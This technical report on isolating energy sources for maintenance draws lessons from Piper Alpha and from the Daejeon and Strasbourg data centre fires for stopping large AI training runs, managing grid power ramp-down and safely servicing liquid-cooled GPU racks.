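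This check only works if someone fills it in. The Center for Chemical Process Safety reports that staff often left out signatures and gas test results, and that the inquiry found people had "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the permit procedure. They might also have left a box for related permits blank.

A handover beside the pump would probably not have revealed the missing relief valve. The valve's position was about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away, and the blind flange fitted there was hard to see from below. An incoming operator beside pump A would have seen an intact pump with its supplies disconnected, which would have strengthened the belief that work had not started. Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers, notes that because of how Occidental organised its permits, operators could discover the missing valve only by checking on site. They would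 have had to follow the relief line up to Module C.

The procedure required operations representatives to inspect the job before suspending a permit, and craft supervisors to return permits to them in person. In practice, the representatives often skipped the inspection and the supervisors often left permits on the control room desk. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* says this happened with the valve permit, which someone had marked "SUSP". The day shift would have learned from a face-to-face conversation that the valve had been removed, but they would still have had to tell the night shift.

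The valve crew's own lock looks like the strongest of these checks, because it would have stopped even people who had not read anything or spoken to anyone. A leak test on the blind flange might have revealed a loose flange, but would not have stopped the night shift from starting a pump that had no relief valve.

Occidental had reasons to suspect that its permits were unreliable. It had pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death that a permit problem had contributed to, and a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about the system at corporate headquarters earlier in 1988. The lead safety operator, who monitored the permits, reported no problems, and managers took this as evidence that the system was working.

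### Cullen's recommendations and current UK guidance

Cullen's report was published on 12 November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 of its recommendations (Barrell, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, 1992). Barrell then ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Recommendation 34 was that operators should harmonise their permit systems but not standardise them, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Offshore Installations*). Soon after the report, the government asked the industry to set up a joint working party on harmonising the systems (Oil & Gas Journal, *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*).

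Harmonising permits mainly helps contractors, who move between sites where "suspended" may mean different things. They made up a large part of Piper Alpha's workforce, and 134 of the people who died worked for contractors, according to CMS's *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals*, a law firm's note on the litigation. But a familiar form would not have told the night shift about the valve unless someone had also linked the valve permit to the pump permit.

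Cullen took a similar approach to pipeline isolation, recommending that each operator demonstrate adequate protection in a safety case, a document setting out how it controls its major hazards. He advised against immediately requiring every installation to have seabed isolation valves, which could cut off a pipeline feeding a fire. This approach let operators choose their methods but made it harder for them to treat a lack of reported problems as proof of safety.

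HSE's main guide, *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), known as HSG250, describes good practice and is not compulsory. In a shorter summary, *Why are permit to work systems important?*, HSE asks companies to plan for the rush of permits at the start of a shift, either by spreading the work out or by providing more people to authorise it. A rushed issuer has less time to look for linked jobs.

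HSE's *Shift handover* divides a handover into three parts: the outgoing staff prepare, the two shifts exchange information, and the incoming staff cross-check that information as they take over. On Piper Alpha, the cross-check would have been the night shift's best chance to notice that the handover had omitted the valve, but only if they had compared what they heard with a list of suspended permits or with the plant itself. Checking the logs would not have helped, because they omitted the valve too.

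HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* asks operators how well they recognise high-risk activities when several jobs are under way at once, how they manage departures from isolation procedures, and whether their audits are good enough to catch violations. It adds that "good procedures alone are not enough", which fits Piper Alpha, where the procedure already required most of what staff failed to do.

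HSE neither requires electronic permits nor warns against them, but it tells companies considering them to assess the risks of changing over from paper, design the interface well, and train people in the permit process as well as the software. This caution seems sensible. Software could have shown the control room every open and suspended permit and blocked the release of pump A while the valve job was unfinished. But staff would have had to record that PSV-504 protected pump A and enter the suspension correctly. A supervisor in a hurry can also dismiss a warning on a screen.

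On Piper Alpha, a valid signature had suspended the permit for the valve work, showing that the work was unfinished. The night shift needed to know this, but the permit was on a desk or in a file in the Safety Office while two supervisors signed a different permit to restart the pump.

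## Two data centre fires where power was not isolated: Daejeon 2025 and Strasbourg 2021

In Daejeon, South Korea, on 26 September 2025, two workers missed a spoken briefing about which breakers to open before dismantling a set of backup batteries. The fire that followed stopped 709 government computer systems. Similarly, the night shift on Piper Alpha restarted a pump because nobody had told them about a missing valve.

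Four years earlier, firefighters in Strasbourg fought a fire at a data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud. The data centre had no single switch that could cut its power, and it took about three hours to cut it all.

### The battery move at Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs data centres for South Korea's government. After a 2022 fire at a commercial data centre in Pangyo, it recognised the danger of keeping lithium batteries in computer rooms and decided to move its own to the basement, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which reports findings by the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection. The work of moving the batteries, which was meant to reduce fire risk, started the Daejeon fire.

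NIRS first said that the power had been off. The Korea Times (2025) reported an NIRS official as saying that workers shut off the supply before disconnecting cables, but sparks appeared anyway. The Asia Business Daily quoted an NIRS statement as saying, "The power was cut off, and the sparks appeared 40 minutes later." Suspicion fell on the age of the batteries, which dated from August 2014 and were about a year past their recommended service life.

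The police reached a different conclusion two months later, as reported in 세계일보's *경찰 "국정자원 화재, 전원 차단 않고 작업해 발생*. The batteries stood in racks, and each rack had a control box on top with its own power switch. Before moving the batteries, the crew should have switched off the UPS and then the control boxes on all eight racks. They switched off only the UPS and the control box on rack 1.

Before work began, a supervisor explained the procedure, including the need to switch off every rack and insulate the connections, but he switched off only rack 1 himself. Two workers missed the explanation because they had gone to fetch a ladder. The site manager did not repeat the instructions when they came back, and they started work with the other racks still on.

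NIRS's statement and the police finding can both be true, because "the power" could mean the UPS or the batteries. Someone who saw the crew switch off the UPS could honestly say the crew had cut the power, even though seven racks of batteries were still on.

Witness statements, seized material and a forensic re-enactment provide strong evidence that the racks were on. The National Forensic Service compared the flash, flying debris and smoke colour in the re-enactment with security camera footage. It ruled out thermal runaway, in which a battery cell heats itself faster than it can lose the heat, as the start of the fire. The exact point of ignition is less certain, but the auditors presumed that sparks jumped between racks 4 and 5, where the crew had not properly insulated the cable ends.

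The batteries were also about 80% charged, according to logs that police cited in October 2025. Korean press reports gave 30% or less as the usual level for moving such batteries. The crew could have discharged them beforehand.

### Who was supervising

NIRS had awarded the contract, worth 3.04 billion won (a little over $2 million), to two companies that had bid jointly. One of them handed its whole share to the other, which hired a third company. That company passed the dismantling and reinstallation to two others, neither of which was registered for electrical work. Korean law generally forbids subcontracting electrical construction.

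NIRS told the police that it thought everyone on site worked for the winning bidders, but it had reasons to check. One bidder missed all ten progress meetings between July and September, and in August the other bidder's site manager reported that outside workers were coming. NIRS did not ask who employed them or require a written work plan. The contractor also said that help from the battery manufacturer would be hard to get and that it had found another firm instead. NIRS accepted this without checking the firm's expertise.

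A written plan listing the eight switches, with a space to sign for each, would have shown that seven had not been signed for. A personal lock might have worked even better, because under a group lockout like SLAC's, the two men with the ladder would have had to look at that list before touching a cable, whether or not they had heard the briefing.

### Why opening the mains breaker leaves the batteries live

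A UPS cannot tell a mains failure from an electrician opening the mains breaker. Either way, it starts drawing on its batteries.

Switching off the UPS stops it from supplying the servers, but its batteries keep their voltage. A lithium-ion cell produces roughly 3.7 volts. Manufacturers connect many cells in a row, called a string, to add their voltages, so a string of 100 cells gives about 370 volts. UPS systems usually connect several strings side by side to the same cables, so any string that is still connected keeps those cables live. The table shows this for eight racks with a typical layout.

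| Action | What it makes dead | What stays live |
|---|---|---|
| Open the mains breaker | The incoming supply | The UPS, the servers and all eight racks |
| Switch off the UPS | The UPS's supply to the servers | The battery cables and all eight racks |
| Switch off rack 1 | Rack 1's link to the shared cables | The shared cables, the other seven racks and the batteries inside rack 1 |
| Switch off all eight racks | The shared cables, once capacitors in the UPS have discharged | The batteries inside every rack |
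| Unbolt the links between battery modules | The high voltage along each string | Each module, at its own lower voltage |

The Daejeon crew had reached the third row. Even if they had switched off all eight racks, anyone unbolting modules would still have been working on live parts, because a battery cell cannot be switched off.

Batteries supply direct current, which is also harder to interrupt than the alternating current of the mains. If a worker disconnects a cable that is carrying current, the current can keep flowing through the air as a very hot arc. Alternating current falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, and the arc can go out each time. Direct current does not fall to zero, so the arc can continue.

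Korea already had rules for this work. The Asia Business Daily's *Support Considered for Replacing Batteries Beyond Manufacturer's Warranty* explains that they require workers to shut off the power, open and check the disconnectors, and discharge any stored energy that could hurt them. For a battery system, a safe sequence would be roughly this:

1. Run the batteries down, days ahead if necessary, and stop the UPS from charging them again.
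2. Transfer the servers to another supply, then switch off the UPS and lock its connections open.
3. Open and lock the breaker on every rack that shares the same cables, including racks that nobody plans to move.
4. Wait for the capacitors in the UPS to discharge, then test for direct voltage at each point that workers will touch. Many pen-shaped detectors respond only to alternating current, so they show nothing on a live battery cable.
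5. Disconnect the cables one at a time and cover each bare end before moving to the next.
6. Separate the string into modules using insulated tools, treating every module as live until it leaves the building.

Running the batteries down mainly makes a damaged battery less likely to burn. Seoul's fire service crushed small lithium cells of two types at different levels of charge (The Korea Times, *Battery tests in Seoul reveal heightened fire risks at full charge*, 2026). Four out of five cells of each type caught fire at full charge, and none did at 50% or 30%. The fire service tested only five cells of each type at each level and warned that a charge below 50% was not proof of safety. A UPS rack also holds far more energy than one small cell, so the results support discharging batteries first but don't establish a safe level. Discharging does little to prevent shocks, because a typical cell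 falls only from about 4.2 volts when full to about 3.6 volts at 30% charge.

Disconnected batteries are also a fire hazard. Technical Safety BC's *Disconnected Electrical Vehicle Charger in Storage Catches Fire* (2025) describes chargers with built-in batteries that a company took out of service in Canada and left in an outdoor yard, disconnected but still 70–80% charged. One later caught fire. At Daejeon, the basement would therefore have needed monitoring and fire protection as soon as the first battery rack arrived.

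### What the Daejeon fire cost

Security cameras recorded sparks at about 8:16 p.m. and a larger explosion about a minute later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *It seemed there was no preparation for the possibility of a fire*. The fire burned out one computer room on the fifth floor, but all the government systems in the building stopped. According to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper from South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), staff had restored 693 of the 709 systems in Daejeon by 14 November. They finished moving the remaining 16 to another centre in Daegu on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

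BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* gives the initial count, which was too low. NIRS corrected it only after recovering the management system that held its inventory. Anyone who needs to confirm that everything in a building is off should keep a copy of the building's inventory elsewhere.

G-Drive, a storage service for civil servants, suffered the worst data loss, about 858 terabytes of files that had no backup elsewhere. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, according to 세계일보's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다*. *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (김, 2026) reports that the auditors also found backups in the same room as the systems they were supposed to protect. Checkpoints from a training run would be equally exposed if a company kept its only copies next to the machines.

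NIRS had no target recovery times, so it began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. NIRS put the damage at 59.7 billion won, or about $44 million. A study for the auditors, which included costs to society, put it at 351.1 billion won.

### Suspects and new rules

By late November 2025, police had named 19 suspects and planned to send the case to prosecutors the following month. They were investigating ten of them for causing a fire through negligence: the head of NIRS and three of its staff, the supervisor, the site manager, the two workers and two employees of the company overseeing the project. They were also investigating ten people from five companies, including the same supervisor, over the subcontracting.

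The auditors reported in September 2026 that a NIRS official had refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. 세계일보 dates the fire agency's decision to inspect to April 2024, while The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) places it five months before the fire. Either way, nobody from the fire agency saw the room before the fire. AI companies have good reasons to restrict access to their data halls, but they could clear a few inspectors in advance.

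The government now allows only companies with a relevant record to bid for public projects that need a high standard of safety, such as installing lithium batteries, according to 이데일리's *제2의 국자원 화재, 제도적으로 막는다* (2026). This will help only if somebody also checks who does the work, since the firms that won the Daejeon contract were not the ones dismantling the racks. The police said they would recommend better manuals for moving lithium batteries and penalties for companies that accept illegal subcontracts. Of these measures, the manuals are the most likely to prevent a repeat of the isolation failure at Daejeon, where seven racks were left on.

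Other changes limit the damage from a future fire. The National Fire Agency began checking whether data centres keep batteries and servers in separate rooms (The Asia Business Daily, *Comprehensive Inspection of Battery Room Separation in Public and Private Data Centers*, 2025). In October 2026 the government announced a plan to make its most important systems recoverable within an hour and to close the Daejeon centre (최, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*, 2026).

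### Strasbourg: three hours to cut the power

The Strasbourg fire broke out shortly after half past midnight on 10 March 2021, among the UPS equipment in SBG2, a building on OVHcloud's site. OVHcloud's founder, Octave Klaba, said that two UPS units had been on fire and that a technician had serviced one of them the day before. BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, could not establish the cause with certainty, so the servicing may have been unrelated to the fire.

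The local fire service's report says that when crews arrived, there were electric arcs more than a metre long around the door of the power room. Cutting off the electricity took about three hours, which the fire service attributed to the lack of a universal cut-off.

The backup power that makes a data centre reliable also makes this sort of delay likely. Cutting the grid supply only brings in the backup sources, so somebody has to shut down each one separately and in a sensible order. At SBG2, the equipment that people would have needed to reach was also on fire.

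Because of the arcs around the door, firefighters could not safely enter the power room or spray water into it from close range. They had to fight much of the fire from outside, with help from a fireboat on the Rhine. The fire destroyed SBG2 and part of the building next to it. Millions of websites went offline, and some customers lost their data permanently because their backups were at the same site.

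It is unclear how much cutting the power earlier would have saved. SBG2 had no automatic extinguishing system, its wooden floors could resist fire for only about an hour, and the airflow that cooled its servers also fed the fire. Firefighters would probably have needed the power off within about the first half hour to make much difference inside. But an earlier cut-off would have let them get closer and might have helped them protect the building next door.

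The Daejeon crew had time to plan and could have isolated the batteries properly in minutes, because all the switches they needed were on the racks in front of them. The people who arrived at the Strasbourg fire that night could not have made up for the missing cut-off, however careful they were, because it had to be designed into the site years earlier.

Once the Daejeon batteries were burning, though, the emergency looked much more like Strasbourg's. NIRS's manual told staff to cut power to the computer room and give firefighters waterproof sheets for the equipment. Financial News reports that staff did neither before firefighters arrived, and that they asked the firefighters to avoid using water. Firefighters also had trouble getting the building's plans. The Asia Business Daily reports that at Pangyo in 2022, the entire power supply was cut before crews sprayed water. This made the water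 safer to use, but it also shut down servers that the fire had not reached.

### Emergency power-off buttons

The Strasbourg data centre lacked a switch such as an emergency power-off (EPO) button, which signals several breakers to trip at once, typically those for the UPS output, the batteries and the cooling. In the United States, the National Electrical Code calls for a similar control, placed where people can reach it during a fire, in computer rooms that use the code's more relaxed wiring rules. Some critical sites can omit it if they meet other conditions, such as having trained staff on duty at all hours.

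Operators dislike EPO buttons because a single press can cut the power even at a site with two power paths, two sets of batteries and a row of generators. A cleaner might press one by mistake, thinking it opens the door, and a fault in the button's wiring can have the same effect. The servers stop without saving anything, and some of the older ones may not start again. At an AI training site, pressing the button in one hall could also stall work in all the others.

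Accidental presses are a good reason to cover the emergency power-off button, add an alarm that sounds before the power goes off, or give each hall its own button, but a much weaker reason to have no quick way of cutting the power. A company that decides against the button still needs a tested plan that lists every breaker and the order in which to open them, and firefighters need a copy they can reach from outside the building.

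An emergency power-off (EPO) button would be a poor way to prepare for maintenance. The crew at Daejeon opened only one of eight breakers, and a button wired to every rack at a site like that would open all eight. But an EPO is a control circuit, so it doesn't count as isolation under the US lockout rule, and anyone could close the breakers again afterwards. The crew would still have to lock each breaker open and test the cables, and the batteries would still be charged.

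## Stopping a large training run without losing work or disturbing the grid

An emergency power-off button stops a training run instantly, and the run loses everything since its last checkpoint. With some warning, staff can save the run first, make sure nothing restarts it, and reduce the power gradually. Once the machines are idle, staff still need to apply locks and test for voltage before anyone touches parts that are normally live.

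### A planned stop, step by step

Each step needs its own evidence of completion, because the command usually returns "OK" long before the work has finished.

| Step | Evidence that it is complete |
|---|---|
| Announce the stop | Every affected team and the electricity supplier have replied |
| Bar new jobs | A small test job stays in the queue and doesn't start |
| Write a checkpoint | The training log gives its step number, and every expected file is in storage |
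| Read it back | A separate job loads it and gets the same error score on the same sample of data |
| Disable automatic restart | No follow-on job is waiting, and the recovery software lists the run as on hold |
| End the job | No training process is left on any machine, and the GPUs' memory is free |
| Drain the machines | The scheduler lists every machine as "drained" and none as "draining" |

Thousands of GPUs may each write part of a checkpoint, and one missing part can make the rest useless. Even a complete set of files can fail to load, for example because of a software bug. But reading the whole checkpoint back takes time, and the GPUs sit idle if the run has to wait for it. A reasonable compromise is to load a recent checkpoint on spare machines the day before the shutdown, which tests the software, and then compare checksums on the final one. A checksum is a short number computed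 from a file's contents, so a damaged file will almost certainly give a different one. Staff should keep the previous checkpoint until the run has resumed.

Some evidence suggests that saving before stopping helps. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that lost substantial work when its training jobs fell back to old checkpoints. For a 123-billion-parameter model a month later, the team added a feature that saves current progress before ending a job, and the losses shrank. The team also started saving more often at the same time, so it is unclear how much the new feature helped.

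Staff must turn off automatic restart before the job ends, since recovery software may treat the ending as a crash. Frazão and Arnaud, in *From the Cluster to the Circuit*, a post for the data centre company Equinix, explain that Nvidia's Mission Control software can restart failed jobs from the latest checkpoint without human involvement. Simpler set-ups can also restart jobs automatically. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, says that staff had to resubmit the job by hand after every error, and recommends Slurm's job dependencies to avoid this. A dependency makes one job wait in the queue until another ends. If staff cancel the running job but forget the one waiting behind it, the run may resume a few minutes later.

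A good final check is to wait longer than the recovery software's restart delay and then look at the queue again to see whether the job has restarted. This is roughly equivalent to pressing the start button in a lockout to confirm that the machine stays off.

### What an unplanned stop costs

The best public record of interruptions to a large training run is still Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It reports 466 interruptions over 54 days while Meta was training its largest model on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta's researchers traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times and automation handled the rest, so restarting was the cluster's normal response to a stop.

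How much work a crash destroys depends on how often the run saves. Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too rarely means redoing more work after each failure. If *C* is the time a checkpoint takes, *T* the interval between checkpoints and *M* the mean time between failures, the share of time lost is about:

*C/T + T/(2M)*

The second term assumes that a failure lands, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's formula:

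*T = √(2CM)*

The Llama 3 run failed 419 times in 54 days, or about once every 186 minutes. The table shows a base case, which assumes a checkpoint pauses training for one minute, and two variations.

| | Llama 3 run, 1-minute checkpoint | Llama 3 run, 10-second checkpoint | 83,000 GPUs, 1-minute checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 186 min | 186 min | 37 min |
| Best interval | 19 min | 8 min | 9 min |
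| Average work lost per failure | 10 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Time lost to saving and redoing work | 10% | 4% | 23% |

On 16,384 GPUs, losing 10 minutes of work wastes about 2,600 GPU-hours, or a little over $5,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. A planned stop right after a one-minute checkpoint wastes about 270 GPU-hours. Both kinds of stop also lose time to restarting, which the formula leaves out.

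The one-minute assumption is probably too pessimistic for Meta. It implies a loss of slightly more than 10% before counting any restart time, but the researchers reported that useful training took up over 90% of the elapsed time.

The last column applies the Llama 3 failure rate per GPU to a single job filling the 83,000-GPU cluster that Ardestani and colleagues described. It shows why larger clusters need much faster checkpoints, but the failure rate is a guess. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, a failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate per GPU, the Llama 3 run would have failed about every half hour, roughly six times as often as it did. Failure counts for newer clusters are hard to find, and Frazão and Arnaud (2026) still used the Llama 3 count of 419. The operators at O'Neil's roundtable knew of no agreed framework for choosing how often to save, but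 Young's formula seems a sensible place to start.

The length of the outage matters more than losing 10 minutes of work. If all 16,384 GPUs sit idle for an hour of maintenance, the company loses 16,384 GPU-hours, even if staff saved the run perfectly. Operators therefore have a strong reason to avoid stopping the whole cluster.

### Rolling maintenance at Meta

Meta (2024) described updating its training clusters a small part at a time. A "maintenance train" takes a few servers out of production, applies every update they need, returns them and moves on to the next few. Meta calls the share of capacity taken down together a maintenance domain, and guarantees that everything outside it stays up.

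Larger domains mean fewer stops but more idle capacity during each one. If each stop takes down 1% of a cluster, a full cycle needs 100 stops, and each could interrupt a job that spans the cluster. Domains of 5% need only 20 stops, but leave five times as much capacity idle during each. Because interruptions are so harmful to AI jobs, larger domains make more sense for them than for ordinary servers.

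Software called OpsPlanner takes servers out of production, puts them back, and prevents maintenance jobs from conflicting. It also protects a reserve of spare capacity. If failures or maintenance use up the reserve, maintenance trains stop automatically. Human planners should follow the same rule and not start optional work on a cluster that is already short of machines.

Meta was writing about software and firmware updates. After OpsPlanner drains a server, a technician still has to isolate it before opening it.

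Rolling maintenance still interrupted the Llama 3 training run. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that automated maintenance interrupted training at least once a day, but it counts only 47 planned stops in 54 days, which is slightly less than one a day. By either figure, planned stops were about a tenth of all interruptions.

### Why the power has to come down slowly

In a training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together, pause together to exchange results, and then start again, whereas the separate machines of most large electricity users rarely switch off at the same moment. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while exchanging data. Ending the job drops all the GPUs to idle at once. The Llama 3 researchers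 saw power draw change by tens of megawatts when the whole job started or shut down.

Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance continuously. If a large load disappears, generators briefly produce too much power, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Starting a large load is also difficult, because generators can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand.

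Utilities may limit how fast a site can raise or lower its power consumption, and how far it can fluctuate in between. They may also restrict regular swings at particular frequencies. Choukse and colleagues found that the power swings in one large job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, close to the natural frequencies of some turbine shafts and long transmission lines. Repeated swings at such a frequency can build up oscillations that damage equipment. This is mainly a danger during a run. When a run stops, the limit on how fast power may fall matters more, because a single drop doesn't repeat.

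Staff can't meet that limit by ending the job one rack at a time, because the GPUs depend on one another and the whole job stalls when the first rack stops. Some equipment therefore has to keep drawing power after the useful work ends. Nvidia's GB200 has three settings for this: a minimum power level, how long an idle GPU stays at that level, and how fast its power then falls, in watts per second.

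Choukse and colleagues tested these settings on GB200s with an artificial load and a minimum of 65% of rated power. The power held steady after the work stopped and then fell at the programmed rate. They also simulated a realistic training pattern, in which a 90% minimum raised energy use by 10.5%. The results are plausible, but they come partly from the company that sells the chips, and a published test on a full-scale run would be more convincing. The feature also wears out with use, so Nvidia included a counter that tracks its remaining life.

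Batteries or capacitors in the racks could smooth short power swings without wasting energy. Absorbing a full shutdown would take far more storage, which is hard to justify for such a rare event, so Choukse and colleagues would have the GPUs handle the final ramp-down in power.

Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster has about 2,300 racks at 49 kW each, which together draw about 113 MW. If the utility allowed the load to fall by 10 MW per minute (an invented figure), staff could take the load off about 200 racks a minute and finish in a little over 11 minutes. The electricity used during that time would cost perhaps $1,000 or less. The delay would cost more because it adds about 15,000 GPU-hours to the outage, but technicians could start work on the first racks while the load on the last ones was still falling.

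Power readings stay high for a while after the useful work ends, as they do with Meta's filler software, so staff should first check the list of running processes to confirm that the job has ended, then use the meters to confirm that power draw has fallen.

### When data centres drop off the grid at once

Planned maintenance did not cause the largest sudden drops in data centre load on record. On 10 July 2024, a failed component on a transmission line caused six short voltage dips within 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data centre load then left the grid, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid. Some of the data centres had controls that count voltage dips and typically switch to backup power after three in a minute. About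 1,260 MW left at the third dip and stayed off for hours because someone has to reconnect sites with these controls by hand.

A larger drop in load followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, reported that a line failure led data centres there to disconnect about 2,970 MW. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. The total was about 3,800 MW, the largest such event PJM has seen. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

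Neither event seriously harmed the grid, and a careless shutdown of one 113 MW cluster would be about 3% of the size of the second event. It could still disturb the voltage nearby, and training sites are growing. Power Magazine reports that NERC counted two drops in data centre load of more than 1,000 MW in 2025, and many smaller ones.

In these events, the data centres had switched to batteries and generators, so their computers could keep working while the grid's meters recorded a large fall in demand. A utility can confirm that a site has stopped taking power from the grid, but it can't tell from that alone whether a training run has stopped.

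The rules for large computing sites are still being written. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) urged grid companies to find out how fast each site expects to raise and lower its power, to run a no-load test where possible before a new site enters service, and to set up direct communication with its operators. Grid companies had to report their progress but face no penalty for failing to act. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the matter is urgent because changes within seconds leave "little or no room for real-time responses". In July 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through voltage dips until 2027.

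Until then, the most useful precaution is to telephone the utility beforehand and say when the load will fall and how fast, so that it can turn down its generators to match. Utilities often compare planned and actual consumption every 5 to 15 minutes, and a site that departs from its schedule may face a penalty.

### Texas Senate Bill 6: who may disconnect a site

Sometimes the grid operator wants the load disconnected. During a severe winter storm in February 2021, millions of Texan households lost power while, as an energy company executive told Utility Dive, nearby industrial users "hummed along". Texas responded to this, and to the growth of data centres, with Senate Bill 6, which took effect on 20 June 2025, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham (2025).

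The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* creates three separate ways to reduce a large site's demand. ERCOT operates the grid for most of Texas. Firm load shed means deliberately cutting off customers to protect the rest of the grid.

| | Firm load shed | Order to sites with backup power | Voluntary service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Non-critical sites on transmission-voltage lines, connected after 31 December 2025 | New or expanded sites of 75 MW or more, with backup generation for at least half their demand | Sites of 75 MW or more that sell this service to ERCOT |
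| Who gives the command | The utility, under a protocol it has prepared | ERCOT directs the utility, which instructs the customer | ERCOT |
| Notice | No minimum; the utility confers with the customer where feasible | "Reasonable notice" that an order may come | At least 24 hours |
| Who may reconnect | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but the site stays down until the emergency ends or it can safely return |

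Under the firm load shed provision, any equipment needed to cut the site's load must be in place before the site connects to the grid. The provision's text contains no 75 MW threshold, although Utility Dive describes one. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* also describes the provision as covering all non-critical loads at transmission voltage. A training site below 75 MW therefore shouldn't assume it is exempt.

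A day's notice leaves ample time for every step of a planned stop. A firm load shed could come with so little warning that the run effectively crashes and has to resume from its last checkpoint. A site that might face one should have a short version of the procedure ready, in which staff save a checkpoint, hold the recovery software and end the job.

The bill concerns demand on the grid and doesn't require anyone to stop computing. A company with backup generators can obey the second type of order by switching them on and continuing to train.

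The bill also does not specify who may restore power after a firm load shed, so that depends on ERCOT's rules or the utility's own protocol. An electrician who opens a panel during such an outage therefore still needs her own lock on the disconnect switch.

### Testing a machine before it rejoins the run

A server that has failed completely is easy to find. A server that works slowly is more expensive, because every other machine waits for it at each exchange of results. The Llama 3 researchers found that a single slow machine could hold back thousands of GPUs. Meta runs three verification tasks on its servers but hasn't published what they contain. A sensible set of tests after maintenance would be:

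1. **Identity.** The server reports the right number of GPUs and the right amount of memory, and its firmware and drivers match those of the other machines in the job.
2. **Load.** The GPUs run at full power long enough to heat up, without memory errors or a drop in speed.
3. **Correct answers.** The GPUs repeat a calculation whose result staff already know. This is to catch silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip gives wrong answers and no error message.
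4. **Network.** The server exchanges data with several others over the fast back-end network at the expected speed.
5. **A short training job.** The server works alongside machines that never left service, and each training step takes its usual time.

Staff should compare each server's speed with that of neighbouring machines at the same time of day. During the Llama 3 run, throughput varied by 1–2% between day and night because midday heat slowed the GPUs. A tight fixed limit could therefore fail a healthy server at noon and pass a slightly slow one at midnight.

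The technician should also close any diagnostic programs before handing the server back. *TrainMover* cites research in which background tasks and network problems slowed training by about 35% on average.

Staff should remove the drain mark only after this, once they have checked that everyone who worked on the server has finished. Once enough machines are back, staff load the checkpoint, raise the power at the rate agreed with the utility, and compare the first few training steps with the log from before the stop. If the error score has jumped, they should stop again and find out why before turning automatic restart back on.

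## Making a liquid-cooled GPU rack safe to work on

After staff save a training run and end the job, the racks are idle but still live, warm and full of coolant. A technician replacing a part has to decide whether to isolate the whole rack or only that part.

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a useful example because NVIDIA and companies that sell versions of it publish much of the service documentation. The rack holds 72 GPUs, twice as many as each of Meta's racks. The GB300 NVL72, a newer version, has a very similar layout.

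### The rack's energy sources

A DGX GB200 rack holds 18 compute trays, which are flat servers with four GPUs each, and nine switch trays that connect the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 User Guide* (2025). Cables called power whips bring alternating current (AC) from a panel outside the rack to eight power shelves. The shelves convert it to direct current (DC) at 50 to 51 volts and feed it to a busbar, a metal conductor at the back of the rack that supplies every tray.

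| Energy source | Size | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| AC supply | Typically 415 or 480 volts | Open and lock the breakers, and pull out the power whips |
| Power shelves | Eight, of 33 kW each | Cut the AC supply to all of them |
| DC busbar | 50–51 volts, and about 2,400 amps in total at full load | Turn off every shelf, then test |
| Capacitors in the power shelves | 65 joules per GPU (GB300) | Wait, then test |
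| Pressurised coolant | Depends on the site | Close the valves, release the pressure and drain |
| Heat | 118 kW into liquid and 18 kW into air (GB300) | Keep coolant flowing until the processors have stopped and cooled |
| Weight of trays and shelves | Lifting warnings for 18–55 kg | Use a lift tool, and slide out one at a time |

The capacitor figure comes from NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, and the heat figures come from Lenovo, which sells a GB300 rack. NVIDIA's component list for the GB200 rack doesn't include a backup battery.

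The rack draws about 120 kW, and four of its eight power shelves can supply 132 kW. The rack can therefore keep running if half its shelves fail, but the busbar also stays fully live if a technician turns off only four of them.

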